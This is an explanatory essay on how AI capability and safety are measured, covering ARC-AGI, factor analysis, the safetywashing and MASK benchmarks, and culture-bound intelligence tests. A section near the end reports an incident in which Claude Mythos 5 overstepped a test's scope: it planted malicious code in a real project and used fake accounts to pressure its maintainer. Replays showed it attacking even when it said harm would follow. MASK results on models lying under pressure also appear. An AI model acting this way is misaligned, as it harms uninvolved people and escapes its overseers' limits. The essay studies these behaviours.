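Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Υ. His ARC tests are instead designed to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone. In ARC-AGI-1, released with the 2019 paper, a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule, which the test taker must work out and apply to a new grid. The puzzles require only *core knowledge*, which people seem to have from birth, such as the idea that objects don't suddenly vanish. Every puzzle is different, so memorizing old ones should not help.

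But a developer can get a model to invent millions of similar puzzles and practice on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the current version, gives evidence that models have had some exposure to such puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the colors in ARC's grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In the formula's terms, such a model has a great deal of experience that its score doesn't take into account. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 now scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025.

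ARC-AGI-3 uses simple video games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no explanation of the rules or how to win. To score each completed level, the benchmark divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the player took, then squares that ratio. (The ratio can't exceed 1.15, and later levels count for more.) If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

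The squaring can change which model scores higher. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each of two equally weighted levels. One model takes 10 actions on the first level and 40 on the second, while another takes 15 on both. Without squaring, the first model averages 62.5% and the second 66.7%, so the second scores higher. With squaring, the averages are 53% and 44%, so the first does.

The human baseline also depends on the designers' choices. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck. When the foundation says that humans can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people solved each one.

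In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%.

These top scores depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Another, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

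The harness affects which of the best current models ranks first. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness. On ARC Prize's main list, which appears to use results from the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra wins by 100% to 97.7%. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under only some conditions, so by that definition GPT-6.2 Astra can play all these games. The standard result is still useful for measuring how well the model plays with only its own notes.

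### What ARC leaves to its designers

The designers also chose which resource to count. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but not the reasoning between them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run covered 55 games and cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game. A person can finish most of the games in a few minutes. In his 2019 paper, Chollet allows that efficiency could instead be measured in computation, time, energy or risk, and people might again outperform the model on some of these measures.

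Models also start the test with everything they learned in training, and the score isn't adjusted for this. The designers limit the advantage by making the private games unlike the public ones and unlike existing video games. A high score is therefore good evidence that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but much weaker evidence about how efficiently the model acquired its other skills.

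In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to work out a goal that the designers have already chosen. It is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The robot that preferred the window to the reward button might learn every rule of a game and still score zero, because something else interested it more than getting out of the first level.

ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether models can create new ideas instead of applying known ones, so its designers will have to decide which new ideas count as successes.

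### Extracting one score from many tests

Chollet assigns values to tasks before measuring anything. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have more often started from the scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. To explain this, Spearman proposed that a *common factor*, which he called *g*, influences performance on all of them.

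*Principal component analysis* is a simple way to reduce many scores to one. It first converts each score to standard units, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. It then finds the *first principal component*, which is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most among test takers, with weights whose squares add up to 1.

Suppose that, across a large group of AI models, any two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, as do any two writing tests, while a mathematics test and a writing test correlate at 0.4. If we test the models on algebra, geometry and essays, the first principal component gives weights of 0.63 to algebra, 0.63 to geometry and 0.46 to essays, and it accounts for 70% of the variation in scores. If we replace geometry with a test of writing summaries, the two writing tests get the larger weights, and the first component still accounts for 70% of the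 variation.

The mathematician in this table is a model that scores one standard deviation above average on every mathematics test and exactly average on writing. The writer is a model with these scores swapped.

| Tests | Mathematician's score | Writer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, essays | 1.26 | 0.46 |
| Algebra, essays, summaries | 0.46 | 1.26 |

Both sets of tests have a strong common factor, but they disagree about which model has more of it.

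*Item response theory* can also produce a single score. It uses the curve in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, and estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests. With the slope *a* set to 1, if one model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, the benchmarks are one unit of difficulty apart. If a second model took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, it is one unit more able than the first and should score about 88% on the easy one.

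The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary here too, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

### The common factor in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve, two tasks with this correlation rank two models in the same order 69% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tasks.

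They concluded that three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modeling, so a change that improves one ability may damage another. However, the sample was small and the statistical fit was rather poor. OpenAI and Cohere had made 17 of the 29 models, and many of those were different sizes of the same system, so they were not fully independent cases.

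David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a two-factor result like theirs, with one factor that is strongly related to scores on every benchmark and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors are correlated, at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22. The first principal component calculated from those correlations would account for about 60% of the variation in the three factors. Whether to describe this pattern as one general ability or three related ones is partly a matter of choice.

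In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham found that the second component, which captures variation left over after the first, mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were then relatively good at working as agents and relatively bad at vision and mathematics. This component affects scores less than the first, but it could matter more to a customer choosing between two models with the same overall score.

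### Scales that don't depend on the other models

A model's score on a principal component can change even if the model stays the same. Adding ten weak models to the comparison lowers the average and changes the spread of scores, so the other models' standardized scores change. It may also change the correlations between tests, and therefore the weights.

One alternative is to rate the questions themselves. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* takes its 18 capability scales from Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), who described each level of difficulty on each scale. A language model uses these descriptions to rate every question, for instance on how much reasoning or specialized knowledge it requires. A model's ability on a scale is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change this number.

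This method gives each model a profile of abilities instead of an overall rank, so the mathematician and the writer would have different profiles. People still have to choose the scales and write the descriptions, and the method still needs an answer key to determine which responses were successes.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides the total score equally among ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

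The equal weights are easy to understand, but they don't follow from the theory. Giving speed the same weight as mathematics makes sense only for some purposes. The score also uses a human standard, so an ability that people lack would add nothing to it.

### Is the common factor competence?

A common factor's weights come from the data, but the answer key doesn't, so the factor can't measure competence independently of anyone's choice of goal. Suppose we mark every wrong answer right and every right answer wrong. The correlations between tests stay the same, so the first component has the same weights and accounts for the same share of the variation, but it now ranks the worst model first. If we reverse the key for just one test, that test gets a negative weight, and the analysis still works. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which models differ most, and the answer key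 determines which end of it we call "more capable".

This hardly matters for algebra, because nobody disputes the answers, but it matters more for subjects on which people disagree. Some tests of values are already included among the tests of ability. In Burnell and colleagues' results, for example, a test for social bias was one of the tasks most closely tied to the reasoning factor.

The common factor could also reflect money rather than a single underlying ability. A company that can afford more computing power and better training data can improve its models across many tasks. Burnham raises the related possibility that benchmark scores rise together because developers work on all the benchmarks at once.

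Burnell and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of this explanation. Larger models scored higher on all three factors, with correlations of 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modeling (using the logarithm of size). A standard formula estimates how closely the factors would be related among models of the same size:

| Pair of factors | Correlation | With size held constant |
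|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modeling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modeling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Much of what the factors shared therefore seems to have come from size. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only 29 models. Ilić and Gignac found a weaker link, in which size explained about a quarter of the variation in their general factor. Even if size explained all of the variation, the general ability might still be real, because a larger network could be better at something that every task requires.

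The best argument that the common factor, *g*, is real is that it changes little when the tests change. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three sets of mental tests, designed by people with different ideas about intelligence. They calculated a common factor for each set, and the three factors correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher. This would be very surprising if *g* just reflected one designer's choice of questions.

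Some of this stability comes from arithmetic. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.56, the total scores on two separate sets of ten tests will have a correlation of about 0.93, whatever causes the pattern. The stability is still useful, because people who would choose different tests, or weight them differently, will usually agree about which of two models is more capable, unless the models are close. When one model dominates another by beating it on every test, they don't have to agree on the weights at all.

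The arithmetic works only if the new tests correlate with the old ones as strongly as the old ones do with each other. Chollet makes a similar point about physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim well and jump far, so athletic tests would have a common factor too, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Such an analysis includes only tests of things that people can do and thought worth testing.

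The correlation can also break down even among tests from the same designers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2 they score 83.9% and 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 Claude scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. The harness may explain part of this last gap, but nobody could have predicted the gap from the first two tests.

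## Safety and ethics benchmarks that mostly track general capability

If scores on most tests rise together, scores on a test of honesty or ethics may rise with them. A company could then train a larger model, see its safety scores improve and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' safety scores with their general capability to find out which tests allow this. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, which the paper notes need not be deliberate. People tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, and researchers who need grants have a reason to describe their work as safety research.

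### The capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues studied models that are now far behind the best. They tested 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o, partly because the researchers could not get the probabilities that some of the tests require.

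To measure general capability, they collected each model's scores on twelve benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense about physical objects. They extracted the first principal component of these scores, which accounted for 78.3% of the variation among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. A model's position on this component is its *capabilities score*. The chat models' capabilities scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

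Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on each safety benchmark. The *capabilities correlation* is the rank correlation between that ranking and the ranking by capabilities score. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They oriented every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, wrong answers raise the score. They also calculated how closely scores on each benchmark followed the amount of computing power used to train the models.

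These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What raises the score | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday actions as people generally do | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
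| BBQ Ambiguous | Not relying on stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing less harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Knowing less that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

If the scores follow bell curves, ETHICS puts two of these models in the same order as the capabilities score about 81% of the time, while the biosecurity test puts them in the opposite order about 85% of the time. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. MATH, a mathematics benchmark that helped define the capabilities score, correlated with that score at 61.5%, less than ETHICS did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

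### Who decides what counts as safer

The sign of a correlation depends on which answers researchers count as safe. More capable models match the answer key more often on both ETHICS and the biosecurity test, yet the two correlations are at opposite ends of the table. Their signs differ only because Ren and colleagues reversed the score on the biosecurity test. The reversal was reasonable, since they wanted to reward developers for removing dangerous knowledge, but without it the biosecurity test would look like another test of general knowledge.

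A benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. In one version of TruthfulQA, models write their own answers. Among chat models, the capabilities correlation for this version is 32.8% when answers are scored only on whether they are true, and 72.9% when they must also be informative. A model that responds "I have no comment" to every question never says anything false, so it scores very well under the first rule but very badly under the second.

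BBQ, a test for social bias, has a second version in which the text settles the answer. This version mainly tests reading comprehension, and its capabilities correlation is 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous version. The BBQ paper presented it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Ren and colleagues complain that developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported high scores on it as safety results.

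GPQA is on the list because its hard questions were meant to help researchers study *scalable oversight*, or how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. But the score counts only correct answers to science questions and involves no supervision, so its high correlation with general capability is unsurprising.

MT-Bench counts as a test of alignment because it measures how well a model's answers suit people's preferences, but people prefer competent help. Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind largely measure capability, which seems right. They also say that many distinctions between alignment and capability make no practical difference, and that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to research.

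The correlation between MT-Bench scores and general capability is not evidence that alignment and capability are the same thing. One argument for distinguishing them is that a system in an unfamiliar situation might keep its skills but pursue the wrong aim. MT-Bench consists of 80 ordinary conversations, so it could hardly detect this. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. A high score on MT-Bench is therefore poor evidence that a model is aligned.

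### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

A language model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Safety researchers care about this because a model with reliable confidence estimates can warn its users when it might be wrong.

Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts. *RMS calibration error* measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. It is the square root of the average squared gap across confidence levels. Lower is better for both, so Ren and colleagues reversed the scores to make higher mean safer.

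On the general knowledge test MMLU, the chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while their calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. These are correlations with accuracy on the same test, not with the capabilities score. Image classifiers showed the same pattern, at 98.5% and 15.2%.

The difference comes from an extra term in the Brier score. Let *c* be a model's confidence in the answer it chooses, and let *a*(*c*) be the share of its answers at that level of confidence that are right. Then:

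$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbf{E}\left[(a(c)-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{E}\left[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term doesn't depend on how well confidence matches accuracy, and it is close to zero for a model that is nearly always right.

Suppose a weak model gets half its answers right and is always 50% confident, while a strong model gets 95% right but is always 80% confident.

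| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Refinement term | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| **Brier score** | **0.25** | **0.07** |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |

The weak model is perfectly calibrated, but the strong one has a far better Brier score. That ranking may be right for someone who has to act on the answers, because 50% confidence in everything is not much use. The Brier score is misleading only if someone presents it as a measure of calibration. Ren and colleagues think it can still work for comparing ways of adjusting a single model, since the model's accuracy then stays about the same.

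Calibration error also sometimes correlates with accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation was 47.9%. It fell to −7.0% after a standard adjustment to the models' confidence, so part of the correlation may have come from how developers had set that confidence. Training models to chat also made their calibration worse on average.

### Knowing what people judge right and acting on it

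ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes moral considerations in everyday situations, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy tests measure how it behaves. Capable models of the time recognized the accepted moral answer well, but they tended to be more sycophantic and to do more harm in the MACHIAVELLI games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge probably measure capability, while tests of conduct may measure something else.

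This agrees with what we see in people, who often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and it fits the distinction between capability and propensity. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the split without measuring the correlation for each benchmark, and some of their results support the warning. Following an instruction is a kind of conduct, yet the correlation was 57.8% on IFEval, which gives instructions such as writing a certain number of words. It was only 16.1% on a harder test in which users try to trick the model into breaking a rule.

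A test of how a model behaves may also require a skill. A model has to work out what a user thinks before it can repeat the user's opinion back, and more capable models may be better at this. Sycophancy had nearly the same correlation among base models, −65.6%, so further training on what people like to hear cannot fully explain it.

A model can also look well behaved because it is incompetent. A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. Ren and colleagues scored resistance to jailbreaks by how often the attack failed, using requests for help with crimes, harassment and other harms. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation between resistance and general capability was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Base models have had little training to refuse anything, so the weak ones most likely failed to produce anything harmful, and the test counted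 this as resistance. Chat models are trained to refuse, which can make a capable model refuse requests it could fulfill and so weakens the correlation. The resistance score therefore combines inability and refusal, in proportions that depend on how the developers trained the models.

### How much a correlation can establish

Children's height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but height is not a measure of vocabulary. Similarly, larger models could become better at both mathematics and moral judgment without these being one ability. Ren and colleagues sometimes write as if a high correlation showed that two tests measure the same thing, but their data cannot distinguish this from a common cause such as model size. Training compute predicted the ETHICS score almost exactly as well as the capabilities score did, and eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes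 of Qwen-1.5.

The practical warning still holds despite this objection. If making a model larger is enough to raise its ETHICS score, a rise in that score is no evidence that anyone has made the model more ethical, whether or not ethics and mathematics are separate abilities.

AdvGLUE is meant to measure resistance to attack. It takes questions from an older language test, GLUE, and adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences intended to mislead models. The capabilities correlation was 61.7% for the original questions and 65.5% for AdvGLUE, so adding the attacks did not make scores track general capability any less closely.

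Another objection is that a real safety property may improve with capability. A model that understands medicine better will probably give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, and patients benefit whether or not the developers were thinking about safety. Ren and colleagues accept this, but reply that making models larger will probably fix such problems anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that it doesn't solve or makes worse.

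That is sensible advice about where to spend research money, but tracking capability doesn't make a safety score less useful to a hospital choosing between two models. An improvement in one property also doesn't by itself make a model safer overall. The same increase in capability that makes its medical answers more reliable may give it more knowledge of how to make pathogens.

The advice also assumes that the trend will continue. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, note that TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more human misconceptions, but rose again with still larger models. Anyone who calculated the correlation early could have concluded that further growth would make the problem worse.

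A benchmark's capabilities correlation can also change with the type of model. For the ambiguous version of BBQ, it was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. The correlation therefore depends on the group of models tested as well as the benchmark, and a new training method may change it, so Ren and colleagues recommend that developers recheck their benchmarks regularly.

The 40% cutoff, below which a correlation counts as low, is a convention. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 68%, by a standard formula that treats the models as independent cases. The interval for ETHICS is 64% to 92%, so its correlation is clearly high. The interval for the ambiguous version of BBQ is −66% to 2%, so there may be no relationship at all. One part of ETHICS, on duties and exemptions from them, had a correlation of 38.8%, so it counts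 as distinct from capability under the 40% rule, although the benchmark as a whole does not.

A low correlation with capability does not make a test good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Scores assigned at random would have no correlation with capability. More realistically, if three quarters of the variation in a benchmark's scores were random noise, a correlation that should have been 80% would fall to 40%. Someone could therefore get a respectable figure by making the benchmark worse. Rank correlations also hide the size of the differences between models. MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, so its correlation of −49.9% means that more capable models tended to rank lower, not that they did much more harm.

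Testing the same model before and after a change meant to make it safer avoids many of these problems. If its general capability stays the same, any gain in safety must have another cause. Ren and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that people will keep doing this. Early researchers on image classifiers used measures of robustness that corrected for general accuracy, but later researchers went back to uncorrected ones. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks with the correction built in, such as calibration error, which is the Brier score without the refinement term.

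### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

TruthfulQA penalizes honest mistakes, such as sincerely repeating a myth, but can give full marks to a model that answers correctly on the test and would lie under pressure. The MASK benchmark, which shares several authors with the safetywashing paper, compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when it has no reason to lie.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. Testers first ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if only two answers are possible. They treat consistent answers as the model's *belief*. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of these prompts, including requests to invent statistics, to continue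 a draft that contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier lie.

A model lies if its statement contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. Suppose the poverty rate was 11.4%. A model that consistently gives the rate as 9%, and still writes 9% in a press release for a politician who wanted a lower number, is honest but inaccurate. A model that knows the true rate but writes 4% is accurate but dishonest.

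Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. This analysis applies the same kind of check as the safetywashing study to newer models, including closed ones. It shows that two measures taken from the same examples can move in opposite directions as models grow.

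Ren and colleagues also checked their labels. On 150 examples, results based on human labels matched the automatic results 86.4% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

The negative correlation may arise because larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, and so have more opportunities to lie, rather than because they are more likely to lie when they have the opportunity. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model also gets credit when it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in half the examples and lies in 60% of those, while a large one has a consistent belief in 90% and lies in half of those. The small model lies in 30% of all the examples and the large one in 45%, so the small model gets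 the better honesty score, 70% to 55%, even though it is more likely to lie when it has a consistent belief.

Many of the pressure prompts also instruct the model to take someone's side, so a model that is better at following instructions may lie more. The lie is a success by the standard of the person who wrote the prompt. MASK instead puts honesty ahead of that person's wishes. Most people would probably agree with this for fraudulent press releases, but it is a choice about ends, and the benchmark could not measure honesty without it.

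Ren and colleagues found that a model can become more honest without becoming larger. Starting the prompt with a sentence telling the model to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of the larger Llama-2-13B by 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal activity raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Neither method eliminated lying.

### A model that called its own attack harmful

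In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, tested how well AI agents could break into computer systems. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

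In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the attack in a simulation. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs the model continued its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

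After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But in every observed run where it continued the task, it attacked, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that told it not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore usually stopped it when information about the harm had not.

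Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked when they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The gap between what the models said and what they did also depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

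While attacking, Mythos 5 often wrote that its target was part of the simulation. It sometimes inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might just as easily have. MASK's rule would treat the model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, which would imply that it knew the attack was wrong and did it anyway. But Mythos 5 may have reached different conclusions in the two settings and had no settled belief.

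Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's reasoning motivated because it tended to conclude that whatever would complete the task was acceptable. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In many of the attacks, the model did not mention possible harm.

In the replays, however, the maintainer really was simulated, so a model that noticed this could attack without harming anybody. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. They still regard attacks in simulations as important evidence, because in July Mythos 5 had claimed that real people were simulated.

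They suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not check this without detailed information about the training. ETHICS consists entirely of direct questions, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still attack the maintainer.

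## Measuring competence where people dispute what success is

Almost everyone agrees that planting malicious code in a stranger's software project is wrong, so people can argue about what Mythos 5 believed when it did this without arguing about what it should have done. Other tasks have no agreed standard. Two editors can agree on every fact about an essay and still disagree about whether it is good.

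### Three ways to lack an answer key

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, but people will learn it later. If two forecasters disagree about whether it will rain on Saturday, a tester can write down both forecasts and wait to see which is right.

Sometimes people agree on the standard but find it hard to apply. Mathematicians agree that a proof with a gap fails, but they may disagree about whether a 300-page argument has one. Adding referees helps. If each of eleven referees is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time.

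Sometimes people dispute the standard itself. One editor thinks an essay should settle a question, and another thinks it should show readers that the question is open. Asking more editors doesn't help, because the result depends on which kind one asks.

Only a disputed standard challenges the idea that we can compare people's competence without choosing their ends. Given the missing fact or enough time, everyone would agree on how to rank the forecasters and the mathematicians. But the editors could still rank two essayists in opposite orders, even with every fact and unlimited time.

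It is hard to tell from a single round of grading why judges disagree, so it helps to have them grade the same work twice. Judges who contradict their own earlier grades are probably having trouble applying a standard, while those who repeat their grades but disagree with each other more likely hold different standards.

### Sorting objects in Liberia

The psychologist Joseph Glick asked rice farmers of the Kpelle, a people of Liberia and Guinea, to group familiar objects that belonged together. Scribner (1976), in *Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research*, reports that the great majority grouped them by use or appearance instead of by category. They might put a knife with a potato, for instance, rather than with the other tools. Other psychologists had taken similar results as a sign of weak conceptual thinking.

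Glick asked the farmers why they had sorted the objects this way. Many answered that it was the clever way, the way that made "Kpelle sense". He then asked them to group the objects as a stupid person might, and they sorted them perfectly by category.

The farmers and the psychologists disagreed about which arrangement was clever, though they could have agreed on every fact, such as what a knife is for. A low score for sorting by category would have been poor evidence of what the farmers could do.

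This famous story is only an anecdote. Scribner tells it second-hand and mentions one person who sorted the objects the stupid way, so it doesn't show how many of the other farmers could have done the same.

Better evidence comes from memory tests. *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971) describes the research project on the Kpelle to which Glick belonged. The project's "tribal adults" were farmers aged 18 to 50 who could not read and knew at most a few words of English. In one test, villagers heard a jumbled list of foods, tools, clothes and utensils and had to recall it. American adults usually recall such a list category by category, but the villagers did not, and they remembered little. When the experimenter asked for all the foods, then for each other category in turn, their performance changed dramatically. Scribner (1974) cites studies in which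 children who had not grouped words by category also grouped them when asked for one category at a time.

The psychologists also had to find out what the right categories were. A Kpelle researcher, John Kellemu, worked out a classification with village elders, who still disagreed about some items after discussing them as a group. A banana is a "town thing" because it is food and a "forest thing" because it grows in the forest.

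### Herbal medicine in Kenya

The children in Sternberg's Kenyan study were 12 to 15 years old, and those who knew more about herbal medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary tests. On the medicine test, they had to identify each medicine and say where it came from, what it treated and how much to take. Sternberg (2001), in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, reports that most of the children had parasitic infections at any given time, so this knowledge was useful to them. The relationship between this knowledge and academic test scores was still negligible or negative after the researchers controlled for the families' socioeconomic status.

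With 85 children, a correlation of about −0.21 is enough to be statistically significant, though it explains less than 5% of the variation in scores. So the result shows that the two tests would rank these children differently, but not that knowing about herbs makes anyone bad at school.

The answer key followed what villagers believe about the medicines, and Sternberg says only that at least some of them appear to work. A clinical trial could settle the factual question of whether a particular herb cures an infection, but it could not settle the separate dispute over whether knowledge of herbs should count for more than vocabulary in judging a child's intelligence.

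One objection is that the medicine test measures what children have learned, not how intelligent they are. Sternberg replies that all intelligence tests measure developing expertise, even tests of abstract reasoning, on which average scores have risen quickly over a few generations. If he is right, the objection applies equally to the vocabulary test, but the ranking then depends on which kinds of expertise one includes.

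Local usage does not settle what counts as intelligence either. In *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001) found that villagers in the region had four concepts of intelligence, one of which concerns respect for others. Only the concept closest to knowledge and skill was related to scores on Western tests. A rude child who was brilliant at mathematics would do well by that concept and badly by the one about respect.

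### Choosing a judge for AI

Developers want scores for tasks such as writing and giving advice, so they have to choose somebody's judgment.

Some evaluators let the public judge which answers are better. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, so the standard is the visitors' own preference. Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had graduate students judge a sample of the same pairs of answers. The students agreed with the visitors 72% to 83% of the time, and with each other about 80% to 90% of the time.

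The site's operators later found that voters tend to favor long answers. When they adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Whether this corrected the voters' mistakes or overruled their wishes depends on whether people are wrong to like long answers. (As with MT-Bench, a high score from voters may mostly reflect general capability.)

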